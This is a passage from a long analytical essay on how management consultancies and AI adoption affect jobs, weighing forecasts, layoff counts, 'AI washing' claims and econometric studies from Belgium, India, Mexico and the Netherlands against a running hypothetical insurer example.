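Social Europe's *Consultants and the crisis of capitalism* draws its evidence largely from government. It cites a British Conservative peer who complained in 2020 that reliance on consultants was depriving civil servants of challenging work and "infantilising" them. It also points to France, where consultancies were deeply involved in the Covid-19 vaccination campaign. By early January 2021 France had given about 5,000 doses, compared with 316,000 in Germany and 139,000 in Spain. These figures don't isolate the consultants' effect, since early totals also depended on whom each country vaccinated first and how it obtained consent.

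The same thing could happen at the insurer. The forward-deployed engineer builds the handlers' working knowledge into the system. If the experienced handlers then leave and the engineer moves on to another client, nobody at the insurer fully understands how the company settles claims. Its managers have to call the consultancy back when the system needs changing, and they will find it harder to judge the next proposal. That weakens the argument that a client freely chooses what to do with advice. The remaining handlers have less to bargain with, because the company no longer depends on what they know.

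Mazzucato and Collington want governments to rebuild their own expertise, for instance through consulting teams inside the public sector. The University of Bristol's *Rethinking the governance of external consultancy in the public sector* is more moderate, accepting that moving work in-house mostly makes sense but adding that public bodies will always need some outside expertise. That seems right for AI, because a small council could hardly keep a team of specialists busy all year. The council could still require the supplier to train council staff and hand over the documentation.

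Lovely's essay describes consultants who serve owners effectively at workers' expense, while *The Big Con* describes consultants who often leave the client worse off too. Both can be right about different projects. Bijnens and colleagues found productivity gains in Belgian companies, which fits Lovely's account of competent consultants better. However, they also found that average wages rose, which does not fit his account of who benefits.

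### The disappearance of middle managers

Consultants are usually hired by a company's top managers and have often recommended dismissing the managers below them. *How McKinsey Destroyed the Middle Class* (Markovits, 2020), an essay in The Atlantic, makes this the centre of a history of American inequality.

In the mid-twentieth century, according to the law professor Daniel Markovits, large American companies spread the work of management across many layers. Foremen and middle managers planned and coordinated, unions took part in running the workplace, and companies trained people for promotion. Someone who stayed at IBM for 40 years might spend more than four of them in paid training. At the grocery chain Safeway in 1939, all but two of the division managers had started behind the checkout counter. Many people therefore shared in the pay that went with management.

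Consultants helped to dismantle this system from the 1970s onwards, as companies embraced the idea that their main duty was to shareholders. McKinsey sold a method called overhead value analysis. One of its consultants, John Neuman, acknowledged in an introduction to the method that overhead costs were typically 70% to 85% "people-related" and that most savings came from reducing the workforce. Another consultancy developed "reengineering", which took an organisation apart and rebuilt it without the parts the consultants considered redundant, usually middle managers. In one unit, AT&T aimed to go from one manager for every five other employees to one for every thirty. Companies cut middle managers at almost twice the rate of other staff.

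Markovits adds that the change created more work for consultants. Companies that had stopped training their own managers had to hire them from elsewhere, including consulting firms, and McKinsey's former staff alone included 70 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. He argues that executives who had moved between industries cared less about making good cars or telephones and more about profit, the one aim all companies share.

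This history shows that consultants designed and sold the methods companies used, but not that companies without consultants kept their middle managers, so the essay doesn't prove the claim in its title. Foreign competition, computers and hostile takeovers also put pressure on American companies in the same decades, and the corporate raider Carl Icahn was independently attacking "corporate bureaucracies".

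Markovits does identify a loss that an ordinary headcount plan can miss, which is that the workers who remain have fewer chances of promotion. Suppose the insurer has one team leader for every ten claims handlers, and the new software also assigns the work and monitors its quality. With 140 handlers and one leader for every twenty, the number of team leaders falls from 20 to 7. There are then half as many team leader posts per remaining handler. In 2020 Markovits already described a new kind of consultancy that used algorithms to automate managers' jobs rather than line workers' jobs.

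### From consultancies to AI companies

Lovely's later book, *Obsolete*, published in September 2026, is about AI companies. Lovely still believes that owners use outside tools against workers, but the book's main argument barely includes the critique of consulting. None of the 18 chapter titles in *Help me launch Obsolete*, Lovely's announcement of the book, refers to consultants, and the excerpt printed there doesn't mention McKinsey. The excerpt describes AI companies as trying to build a machine that "produces labor itself", and calls the project an "inequality engine" run to maximise value for shareholders.

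McKinsey needs clients with employees to reorganise, whereas the machine Lovely describes would let owners do without most employees. His point about who pays readily applies to AI suppliers, since employers buy AI too. The points about cover and benchmarks apply less well, because a company that could replace its whole staff cheaply would hardly need an expert report to justify doing so.

Automation can weaken workers before it replaces them. Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), an extract from Lovely's book, describes how the computing pioneer Charles Babbage valued machines partly as a check on the "idleness" and "dishonesty" of the people who worked with them. Lovely argues that automation reduces workers' bargaining power and makes it harder for them to organise. In Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), the technology journalist Brian Merchant,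 who has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI, similarly describes employers using the technology as leverage over their staff. A review of the book, Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), begins with a software engineer whose colleagues now respond to hard problems by asking why he doesn't "just give it to Claude". He still has his job, so a count of jobs lost would not include him. But he feels replaceable, and an employee who feels that way is unlikely to ask for a raise.

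### Objections to consulting and objections to capitalism

In 2019, Lovely called McKinsey "capitalism distilled" and wrote that people's views of the firm would largely follow their views of capitalism. Those who see markets as the greatest source of human progress would think a firm that makes companies more efficient does good, while those who see markets as a threat to governments, nature and the poor would consider it a "co-conspirator".

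National Review rejects that description but shares much of the hostility to McKinsey. Its writer argues that markets at their best replace old products and methods with new ones, while McKinsey mostly offers small efficiency gains, which Lovely himself had called "technocratic incrementalism". The writer sees the firm as more like a government bureaucracy than an entrepreneur, blames elite universities for supplying it with ambitious, amoral graduates, and accuses Lovely of overlooking its work for Chinese state-owned companies. The magazine still calls removing McKinsey's influence from society a "worthy" goal.

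The reply shows that someone can favour markets and still object to McKinsey. It deals much less with workers, and it doesn't explain why a claims handler should care whether the firm that planned her dismissal was bureaucratic or entrepreneurial. Mazzucato and Collington take a position between the two. They regard consultancies as symptoms of deeper problems in capitalism, which the industry profits from but did not create alone.

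One way to separate the objections is to change who does the planning, and then who owns the organisation. In one case, the insurer's own staff draw up the plan to cut 60 posts, without consultants. In another, consultants draw it up for a worker-owned insurer or a public agency.

| Objection | If the company plans the cuts itself | If workers or the public own the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Options that threaten senior managers go unexamined | Mostly remains, since managers also set the scope for their own staff | Remains if managers still set the scope |
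| Outside experts give managers cover | Weakens, unless managers find another authority to cite | Remains, and ministers may want cover as well |
| Shared benchmarks spread the same cuts | Weakens, though companies can still copy what rivals announce | Remains; hospitals and universities use benchmarks too |
| The organisation loses its own expertise | Weakens, though experienced staff may still leave | Remains; government is the main case in *The Big Con* |
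| Savings go to shareholders instead of staff | Remains in full | Disappears or becomes a dispute about budgets and taxes |

The complaints about cover, benchmarks and lost expertise are largely about consulting, and a critic who favours markets can make them. The complaint about who receives the savings is about ownership and bargaining power, and it applies equally to employers that never hire consultants. The complaint about unexamined options is mainly about who runs the organisation, so giving staff a say over a project's scope would address it better than changing advisers.

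In 2023, Lovely proposed that governments investigate McKinsey and that universities ban it from recruiting on campus, or at least warn their students about it. National Review considered both steps reasonable but doubted that an investigation would do much beyond revealing more information. Neither step would stop the insurer from cutting 60 posts. Lovely had observed in 2019 that if McKinsey disappeared, its recruits would go to Bain and BCG. The insurer could then hire one of those firms for the same project.

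## The case that AI is oversold and used to excuse job cuts

A third group of critics argues that consultancies sell more automation than clients can use, and that employers blame AI for job cuts that have other causes. This conflicts with Lovely's view that consultants serve managers too well. If the insurer's claims model performs poorly, the consultancy has failed its client, and the insurer either would have cut the 60 jobs anyway or will have to restore them. Lovely and these critics agree mainly that executives can avoid blame for job cuts by citing AI, as easily as by citing a consultant's report.

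The claim that AI is oversold and the claim that it is used to excuse job cuts need separate evidence. An employer can sincerely dismiss people because of a model that later disappoints, and it can also blame a layoff on a model that works well but had nothing to do with the decision.

### From tasks to hours to jobs

Much of the public debate about AI and jobs starts from forecasts that consultancies publish, partly to attract clients. The best known come from the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's research arm. In 2025, Yee and colleagues at the institute estimated that existing technology could automate 57% of US working hours. They used government databases to break about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities. For each activity, they identified the capabilities people use, such as logical reasoning or fine motor skills, and the level of proficiency required. They then judged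 whether any existing technology, including systems demonstrated only in a laboratory, reaches that level. The 57% is the share of working time that people spend on activities that pass this test.

That calculation leaves out whether automation would save anyone money. To turn technical potential into a forecast, the researchers have to assume how fast companies will adopt the technology, which depends on wages, installation costs and regulation. Yee and colleagues point out that electricity took more than 30 years to spread, and that in 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its software in the cloud. Next, the researchers convert hours saved into jobs by assuming that employers can combine scattered hours into whole posts. Finally, they have to allow for changes in how much customers buy.

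The estimate of lost jobs can shrink at every step. At the insurer, a model could do the work of 80 of the 200 claims handlers, but staff have to check its output, which reduces the saving to 60 posts. If the engineers connect the model to only two-thirds of the department's claims by 2028, the saving falls to 40. If the number of claims also grows by 10%, the insurer needs 176 handlers instead of 160, and the cut is 24 posts. A newspaper that reported 80 lost jobs would have overstated the cut more than threefold, even though the model could do the work of 80 handlers. About 20 people leave the department in an ordinary year, so the insurer might not have to dismiss anyone.

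Estimates of technical potential can also be too low, because they describe the technology of a particular year. The 57% estimate reflects what machines could do in 2025.

In MGI's latest national forecast, the headline figure shrinks in the same way. Automation could absorb half of US working hours by 2035, according to Fortune's *McKinsey* (Estrada, 2026). In the forecast, *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), this would reduce demand for labour by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs, or less than a quarter of current employment, while growth elsewhere would create demand for more than 40 million. About 11 million people, or 7% of employees, would have to change occupation, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how quickly employers adopt automation. Headline writers can therefore choose among half of all hours, less than a quarter of jobs and 7% of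 workers, all from the same model.

The 40 million new jobs are harder to check than the 36 million lost ones, because Ramírez and colleagues expect some of them in occupations "that we cannot yet imagine". They call their figures "model outputs under a base set of assumptions", and changing one assumption can change the results substantially. McKinsey also estimated in October 2026 that cost-effective use of AI in selected tasks could be worth $2.52 trillion a year worldwide. When its analysts raised the cost of AI by 30%, the estimate fell by a third, to $1.67 trillion, as EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026) reports. A client's business case can be just as sensitive to the price of AI.

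*AI & Jobs*, by the advocacy group TechEquity, reviews 28 of the publications that news articles cite most often on AI and jobs. Thirteen concluded that AI is causing or will cause significant displacement. TechEquity objects that some of the most cited studies rely only on AI companies' own data about how people use their products, which doesn't show what employers then do about staffing.

### An early forecast and what happened

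McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) estimated that between 16 and 54 million American workers might need to find a new occupation by 2030. Some news reports turned the upper figure into a warning that automation could put a third of US employees out of work.

Nothing like that has happened so far. The US unemployment rate was 4.1% in October 2026 and has been below 5% since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). It was also 4.1% in December 2017, when MGI published the forecast. But the unemployment rate is a better test of the headlines than of the forecast, because someone who leaves a call centre and finds work in a hospital has changed occupation without adding to the rate for long. The forecast also covers another four years, and its highest figure is more than three times its lowest, so only an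 extreme outcome would prove it wrong.

It is more revealing to set MGI's forecasts side by side.

| Published | What MGI estimated | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | US workers who might need a new occupation by 2030 | 16 to 54 million |
| 2024 | Working hours that companies could automate by 2030 in Europe and the US, in a middle scenario | Up to 30% |
| 2025 | US working hours that existing technology could automate in theory | 57% |
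| 2026 | US workers who might need a new occupation by 2035 | 6 to 16 million |

The 2024 figure comes from McKinsey's *A new future of work*. The highest estimate of occupational change in 2026 equals the lowest in 2017, although AI systems can now write software and deal with customers, which they could barely do nine years ago. The two forecasts cover periods of different lengths and use different methods, so the drop is imprecise, but it suggests that assumptions about adoption and demand affect the result at least as much as what AI can do. McKinsey's analysts make similar assumptions when they tell an insurer how many jobs a model will let it cut.

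### Projects that stall

In 2025, people arguing that AI projects fail usually cited *The GenAI Divide*, a report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. News coverage repeated its claim that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The report drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 public projects. It counted a custom AI tool as a success only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Around 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into regular use. The 95% therefore includes companies that never tried one. Among those that ran a pilot, about one in four succeeded, which is a poor rate but not unusual for new software. The models were also much weaker than those on sale at the end of 2026.

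In early 2026, researchers including economists at the Atlanta Federal Reserve published a larger study, a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries. About 90% said AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. The accounting researcher Mark Ma cites the result in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). The survey uses a different standard from *The GenAI Divide*. A company can fall into the 90% because its AI project collapsed or is still running, or because it hardly uses AI. The executives also answered before most of 2026's models were released.

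In McKinsey's 2026 survey, by contrast, eight in ten respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive. Both findings can be right. If the insurer's handlers write letters in half the time but the letters then wait a week for a manager's approval, every handler is more productive but the company settles no more claims. People may also overestimate how much time a tool saves them. Respondents to the same survey reported far fewer job cuts because of AI than respondents had expected a year earlier.

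In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, says AI projects fail because managers ask what they can automate instead of starting from a business problem and testing whether AI solves it better than the current method. Consultancies often begin their diagnosis with that question too. At the insurer, customers may be complaining mainly about slow payments, and reading claims faster won't help if the delay is in the bank transfer.

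These surveys are evidence that companies have so far automated less than forecasters and executives expected. They are weaker evidence that consultants oversold automation, because none of the figures separates projects run by consultants from those clients ran themselves. If consultants' experience is as useful as their defenders say, their projects should fail less often. Consultancies have the records to make this comparison, and it would be useful to clients.

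### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

The main American count of AI-attributed job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which companies hire to help dismissed staff find new work. The firm records announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 160% more than in the same months of 2025, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Employers have attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023, when the firm began to track it separately, and two-thirds of those came in 2026.

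AI's share of announced cuts rose from about 5% to 21%, partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the eleven-month total at 692,510, down 41% from a year earlier. More than half of that drop came from government, where cuts were unusually large in 2025.

Employers blamed AI for 112,713 cuts up to July, for fewer than 9,000 in the next three months combined, and for 20,992 in November. These swings are too abrupt to reflect the pace of office automation. A few large announcements can move the count, and there was at least one in November, when Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Employers in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, announced 15,790 cuts that month, compared with 1,380 a year before. One company's plan for the next four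 years may therefore explain much of the November increase.

The announcements are also spreading beyond technology companies. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most in any month on record, although not all were because of AI. Allstate, one of the largest American insurers, plans to reduce staff as part of an AI efficiency programme. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer goods makers and insurers were now tying AI to "long-term plans for how the work gets done". These plans are also forecasts, and the companies may end up keeping some of the jobs.

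Employers attributed 54,694 job cuts to AI and 128,255 to restructuring in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). The AI figure may be too high, because employers can blame AI when the main problem is falling sales, which sounds worse to investors. But they can also reorganise a department around AI and call the result a restructuring, which would make the figure too low. The figure also omits posts that companies quietly leave vacant.

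Even taken at face value, the job cuts attributed to AI this year amount to about one American job in 1,100. On the idea that AI is replacing workers en masse, Magrini says "we are not seeing that in the labor data". Serious losses in one occupation or among people just starting work may not show up in national figures, but those figures rule out the mass unemployment some headlines describe.

### What else can explain an "AI" layoff

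The cost of AI can lead to job cuts even when AI doesn't do anybody's work. Ma and colleagues examined hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by American public companies over five years, and found that the two increased together. Ma thinks managers who have spent heavily on AI cut staff because they need quick savings to justify the expense. Some companies dismissed people before investing, to free up money for AI.

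The pattern doesn't prove that investment caused the cuts. Many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic and were shrinking in the same years they discovered generative AI. Share prices are more informative. On average they barely moved after the layoff announcements, and in more than half of cases the reaction was negative or close to zero, although shares in the payments company Block jumped. An executive who mentions AI only to please shareholders will therefore usually be disappointed. If investors had believed that AI would do the same work for much less money, gains should have been more common.

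Ma also offers an explanation for the stalled projects. His team analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and found that comments about AI were much more negative than other comments. Companies whose staff felt worse about AI were also less productive. The insurer needs its handlers to report the model's mistakes and explain awkward cases to the engineer, but they have little reason to help if they expect to lose their jobs to it. People at struggling companies may also be gloomier about everything, including AI.

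Critics call it "AI washing" when a company blames AI for job cuts that have another cause. The main example in *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) is the Australian airline Qantas, which is cutting 850 jobs in an AI overhaul with Accenture while also moving some office work overseas. The staff's union accused the airline of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, cut roles in its AI venture with Accenture, and some of that work went to India.

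One way to test whether AI replaced the workers is to look at who does the work a year later. If nobody does it, the employer has automated it. If 850 people do it in another country, the employer has found cheaper labour. If 300 people abroad do it with the help of a model, both explanations are partly right. Outsiders rarely get the overseas staff numbers this test requires. Systems integrators blur the distinction by selling AI and outsourced labour in the same contract, so the client may see only a lower price for running the department.

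Comparisons between companies have not settled whether AI is an excuse for job cuts. The Jerusalem Post's *The dirty trick behind the massive tech layoffs* reports that companies that adopted AI intensively increased their workforce by 10%, and treats this as proof that chief executives are using AI as an excuse. But a company with rising sales can afford both more staff and more AI. CFi.CN reports contrary research, which found that cuts are relatively common at large companies that use AI and that the effect is stronger on employees early in their careers. Companies that adopt AI could also grow on average while AI eliminates particular jobs, which would fit BCG's forecast for call centres and software engineers.

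### Cuts that employers reversed

The clearest evidence that an employer overestimated AI is when it asks workers to return. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to cope. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and offered to let the employees stay.

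The Swedish payments company Klarna partly reversed course. In 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that focusing too much on cost had lowered service quality. The company began recruiting human agents again, but its total staff kept shrinking.

Both employers misjudged what a particular system could do in 2024 or 2025, and a better model might handle the same calls now. The Australian case came to light because a union had the call figures and used them to challenge the bank. Where staff have no union, an employer that makes the same mistake can respond by letting customers wait.

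### The consulting firms' own cuts

Consulting firms are a useful test case because they use the tools they sell and have also cut some of their own jobs. McKinsey shrank by about 5,100 people, or 11%, between the end of 2023 and May 2025. That reversed less than a third of its growth since 2018, when it employed about 28,000. Demand had also weakened. Bloomberg's *Ex-McKinsey Consultants Are Training AI Models to Replace Them* (2025) describes several years of difficulty for the industry in Britain, China, Saudi Arabia and Australia.

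BCG is a rough comparison for McKinsey because it sells similar work and has similar AI tools. Its staff grew from about 32,000 to 33,500 between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If AI were the main reason McKinsey's staff shrank, BCG's should have shrunk too. Overhiring and weaker demand at McKinsey explain the difference better, although BCG may have used the time AI saved to take on more projects.

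AI is a more convincing explanation for some of McKinsey's later cuts. The firm laid off about 200 technology staff, or 0.5% of its workforce, and attributed this to the automation of support roles, according to the OECD's *McKinsey Lays Off 200 Tech Employees as AI Automates Support Roles*, an AI-generated summary of press reports. Il Post's *L'intelligenza artificiale ha stravolto le società di consulenza* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 McKinsey announced a plan to cut about 10% of its staff, mainly in support roles and among junior analysts and researchers. Three-quarters of McKinsey's employees use its internal assistant, Lilli, which reduces the time they spend on research and processing information by about 30%. Junior analysts and researchers do these tasks, so the cuts are consistent with automation, but McKinsey could also have chosen them to save money while keeping the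 consultants who bring in clients.

Accenture's example shows that an announcement of job cuts can be a poor guide to whether a firm is shrinking. In September 2025 it said it was quickly dismissing people it did not expect to be able to retrain for AI work, as part of an $865 million restructuring. It had about 779,000 employees at the time and now has 814,000. People lost their jobs, but the firm as a whole was changing its mix of staff and growing. A consultancy also has a reason to mention AI when it cuts jobs, because doing so advertises the AI services it sells.

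Paul Griggs, who runs PwC in the United States, says the firm is hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists, according to *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job* (Stan, 2026). Weak demand alone could explain the smaller graduate intake, since not hiring is the cheapest way for a firm to shrink, but it doesn't explain the demand for data scientists. AI suppliers are also targeting junior consultants' work. According to documents that Bloomberg obtained in 2025, a contractor had engaged almost 150 former employees of firms including McKinsey, Bain and BCG to train AI models on entry-level consulting tasks. If those models succeed, layoff counts will miss many of the lost jobs, because firms will never have hired the graduates who would have filled them.

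## Do consultants cause job losses, and what happens to the workers?

If the insurer cuts 60 posts after hiring consultants but would have cut 50 without them, the consultants caused 10 of the losses. The other 50 come from the technology, falling sales or plans the managers already had. To separate the two, researchers have to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the consultants, and they first need a list of the consultants' clients. The economist Simon Jäger, who helped reconstruct such a list for Belgium, told Princeton SPIA that there were "a lot of strongly held views, yet hardly any systematic data".

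### How the Belgian study works

Bijnens and colleagues searched Belgium's value-added tax records for the 42 tax numbers of the ten largest strategy and management consultancies to identify their clients. Of about 287,000 companies, 918 had paid at least one of these firms between 2002 and 2023. The median client had 90 full-time employees, while the median company that never hired these consultancies had two or three.

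The economists then looked for the year in which a client's spending on consultants jumped. A jump counted if the company spent at least €50,000 and at least three times its average for the previous three years, and they used only the first jump at each company. This gave them 313 first major engagements. Spending rose by about €640,000 on average in the year of the jump, or 3% of the client's payroll, and a year later fewer than 40% of the clients were still buying. (The median client's yearly spending of €245,000, mentioned earlier, appears as €328,000 elsewhere in the paper, and the chart fits the higher figure.)

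Consultancies' clients tend to be larger and faster-growing before they hire consultants, so comparing them directly with ordinary companies would mislead. Bijnens and colleagues therefore built a synthetic comparison group from companies in the same broad sector that never bought from the ten consultancies. They weighted these companies so that their average matched the clients' trends, including staff growth, over the four years before the project. They then followed both groups through the year of the project and the next four years.

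Suppose a client goes from 1,000 employees to 980, while its comparison group, scaled to the same size, goes from 1,000 to 1,004. Under this method, the estimated effect of consulting is 24 lost jobs, although the client's headcount fell by only 20.

### Jobs, pay and dismissals

Over the five years, employment at the clients was on average 2.4% lower than if it had followed the comparison group, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 2%. For a company of 1,000 people, the best guess is 24 fewer jobs, but the data are also compatible with 69 fewer or 21 more. If the insurer has 1,000 employees, its plan to cut 60 posts falls inside that range. The study therefore doesn't prove that consultants cause job losses, but it can't rule out sizeable ones.

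Value added per worker (what a company earns after paying its suppliers, divided by its number of workers) rose by 3.6%, an estimate that is barely statistically significant. Revenue and total value added rose by about 1%, and neither increase is statistically significant. If the point estimates are right, about two-thirds of the productivity gain came from having fewer workers rather than producing more. Defenders who cite the productivity gain and critics who cite the job cuts may therefore be describing the same effect.

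The 2.7% rise in average wages is a much more precise estimate, with a standard error of 0.6 points. Executives' raises don't explain it, because large Belgian companies typically pay executives as outside contractors. But if 2.4% fewer people earn 2.7% more on average, the total wage bill hardly changes. The economists' favourable view of consulting rests partly on workers' share of the companies' income holding steady, which is also consistent with the same money going to slightly fewer people.

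The average wage can rise without anyone getting a raise, because it also goes up when low-paid staff leave. That effect alone is probably too small to explain the whole increase. If 2.4% of the staff left and all of them had earned half the average wage, the average would rise by only about 1.2%. The companies could have added the rest by filling vacancies with better-qualified, better-paid people. There is some reason to suspect this, because earlier studies found that companies pass on about a tenth of a productivity gain in wages. Here that would mean a raise of less than 0.4%, but the Belgian clients seem to have passed on three-quarters. However, the balance between white-collar and blue-collar staff barely changed, so any upgrading must have happened within those groups.

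The clients also dismissed more people. Bijnens and colleagues call the increase small and show its size only on a chart. The share of staff who left for any reason did not change, which implies that fewer resigned or retired.

Agency workers lost work too. The hours that clients bought from temporary work agencies fell by 0.6 percentage points as a share of all hours, equivalent to roughly six full-time workers at a company of 1,000. The economists read this as a sign that consultants don't push clients towards outsourcing. But agency staff don't count in a client's headcount, so their losses come on top of the 2.4% fall in headcount. The estimate for agency hours is also statistically much firmer than the one for employment.

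Middle managers did better than Markovits's history of American companies suggests. The share of managers in the clients' workforce stayed the same or rose slightly, and the clients did not close more sites.

### What the Belgian data leave out

The synthetic comparison can't fully make up for the lack of random assignment, because it matches companies on their past and managers hire consultants for what they plan to do next. If a board has already decided to shrink the company and hires a consultancy to work out the details, the study counts the whole reduction as an effect of consulting. If a board hires one to plan an expansion, the new jobs count as an effect too, and hide cuts elsewhere. Researchers normally test a comparison group by checking that it followed the same trend as the clients before the consultants were hired. Here the weights guarantee that it did, so the test is uninformative.

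The comparison companies may also have hired consultants. Bijnens and colleagues left out the Big Four because the tax records don't separate those firms' consulting from their audit and tax work. A company that paid Deloitte to reorganise its offices could therefore appear in the data as one that used no consultants. This would make the estimated effects of consulting, good or bad, smaller than the real ones.

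The sample excludes banks and other financial companies because they file different accounts, so it would not have included the insurer. It would not have included a government department either. The economists also kept only companies that survived from four years before the project to four years after it, which reduced the 313 clients to 296. A rougher comparison suggested that clients were more likely than other companies to survive, but the economists warn that healthier companies may be more likely to hire consultants.

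The age of the projects is a more serious problem for anyone interested in AI. Because the data end in 2023 and the study follows each client for four years, every project in the analysis began in 2019 or earlier, at least three years before ChatGPT was released. Clients' spending on staff barely changed relative to their income, which Bijnens and colleagues take as evidence that the consultants did not cause much automation. The results are therefore a weak guide to projects whose whole purpose is automation.

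The average can also hide large differences between clients. If half of them grew by 3% because of a project and the other half shrank by 8%, the average would be a fall of 2.5%, close to the actual estimate. When Bijnens and colleagues split the sample by revenue, their best estimate for the larger companies was that revenue fell after the consultants came, while the smaller ones grew. They found no group in which average wages dropped.

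### What economists and consultants expected

Before publishing, Bijnens and colleagues asked 70 academics and the 37 consultants in their survey what they thought consulting does. Of the consultants, 79% agreed that it makes companies more productive and helps them grow, compared with 51% of the academics. Only 10% of the consultants agreed that companies usually hire them to cut costs and shift income from workers to managers and shareholders, compared with 45% of the academics.

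The academics' and consultants' views were closest on whether consultants mainly lend legitimacy to decisions that managers already favour. Academics agreed with this description more than any other, at 64%, and 52% of consultants also agreed, even though critics use it against them. One respondent wrote that consultants handle problems that are "too political to solve internally". The economists recruited the consultants through Princeton's alumni network and their own contacts, so the sample may not represent the industry.

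Both groups also predicted what the Belgian data would show.

| Change at clients over five years | Academics predicted | Consultants predicted | Bijnens and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | −1% | Just under +1% | −2.4%, not clearly different from zero |
| Revenue | +4.6% | +15% | +1.3%, not clearly different from zero |
| Revenue per worker | +3.5% | +10% | +5.8% |
| Average wages | +0.5% | +2.4% | +2.7% |
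| Dismissal rate | +4% | +0.7% | Small increase |

The consultants were nearly right about wages and closer than the academics on dismissals, but far too optimistic about revenue. A consultant who sincerely expects a project to raise sales by 15% can tell staff that growth will protect their jobs, but in Belgium most of that growth didn't happen.

Neither the survey nor the tax records can show how often consultants only provide cover for job cuts. The tax records would look the same whether or not managers would have made the cuts without the consultants.

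### Randomised trials in India and Mexico

When a lottery decides who gets consulting advice, managers' hidden plans can't affect the choice. *Does Management Matter?*, by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, describes an experiment in India that gave randomly chosen plants free advice from an international consultancy and compared them with plants that did not receive it. The plants belonged to large textile firms with about 270 employees on average. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, as the plants improved quality and efficiency and held less stock. Within three years the firms had opened more plants, which probably meant more jobs, although a firm can add plants without employing more people overall.

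The Mexican trial measured jobs directly. *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises* (Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar, 2018) studied 432 businesses in the state of Puebla that had applied for subsidised advice. A lottery selected 150 to be offered it, and 80 accepted. Each met a local consultant for four hours a week for a year. The businesses had 14 employees on average, and most owners had no management training. One was a pet shop whose owner had taken out a second loan to repay the first and couldn't pay the eight employees. Its profits later rose by half, according to Kellogg Insight's *What a Difference a Year (with a Consultant) Makes* (2018).

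After one year, the businesses offered consulting by lottery were more productive but had not clearly hired more people. Over the next five years, according to social security records, they had 57% more employees and a 72% higher wage bill than expected from the comparison group. Kellogg Insight describes this as the growth of firms that received consulting, but it was measured across all the businesses offered it, including those that declined.

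The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Bruhn and colleagues could match only 253 of the 432 businesses to the records, and the agency gave them group averages instead of figures for each business. Average staff in the group offered consulting rose from 6.3 in 2006 to 15.4 in 2014, while the comparison group went from 8.6 to 10.2. But the standard deviation in the first group rose from 12 employees to 79 over the same period, so a few businesses that grew very large could account for most of the average gain. The difference in staff between the groups was not statistically significant in any single year. Some of the increase may also come from owners registering people who already worked for them, though the researchers think this would have shown up sooner.

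Even so, the trials are good evidence that consulting can raise productivity without shrinking the workforce. This is most likely because of what the clients asked for. The government of Puebla paid for the programme to create jobs, and told the consultants to find out what was keeping each business from growing. In eight case studies, the most common topics were defining the company's mission, keeping accounts and working out who was responsible for what. Only one business worked on cutting costs, by bargaining with its suppliers. By contrast, an insurer might hire a consultant to cut the cost of processing claims.

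The clients also had more to learn than large Belgian companies, which have kept proper accounts for decades. A business that starts keeping proper accounts may discover which products make money and expand them. That difference may be why the Belgian companies' productivity gain was about a fifth of the one in India.

### What happens to people when their employer automates

None of these studies follows the people who leave. The former employer's accounts look the same whether a claims handler finds similar work in a month or never works again. *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) combines Dutch records that track individuals from job to job with figures on what companies spent on automation services from outside suppliers. This spending is closer to an AI installation than anything in the Belgian data, since the client is paying someone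 else to automate its work.

Companies tend to buy automation in bursts, with one large project and then little for several years. The researchers used these bursts the way the Belgian study used jumps in consulting fees. Their data ran from 2000 to 2016 and covered all private industries except finance. After a burst, people who already worked at the company became more likely to leave. Over five years, existing staff lost wages worth 9% of one year's earnings, or €3,600 for someone earning €40,000 a year.

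The average loss seems modest because it includes everyone who was there at the start, even those who stayed and lost nothing. If one worker in ten bore the whole loss, that person would lose €36,000, or nearly a year's pay. Losses were larger at smaller companies and among older and middle-educated workers. *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the study, also found that the longest-serving workers lost more, and that unemployment and other benefits replaced only part of the lost income.

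People lost income mainly because gaps between jobs left them working fewer days, while their rate of pay changed little. This suggests that quick help finding another job would be worth more to the insurer's handlers than a later top-up for lower wages, though what they are owed is a separate question.

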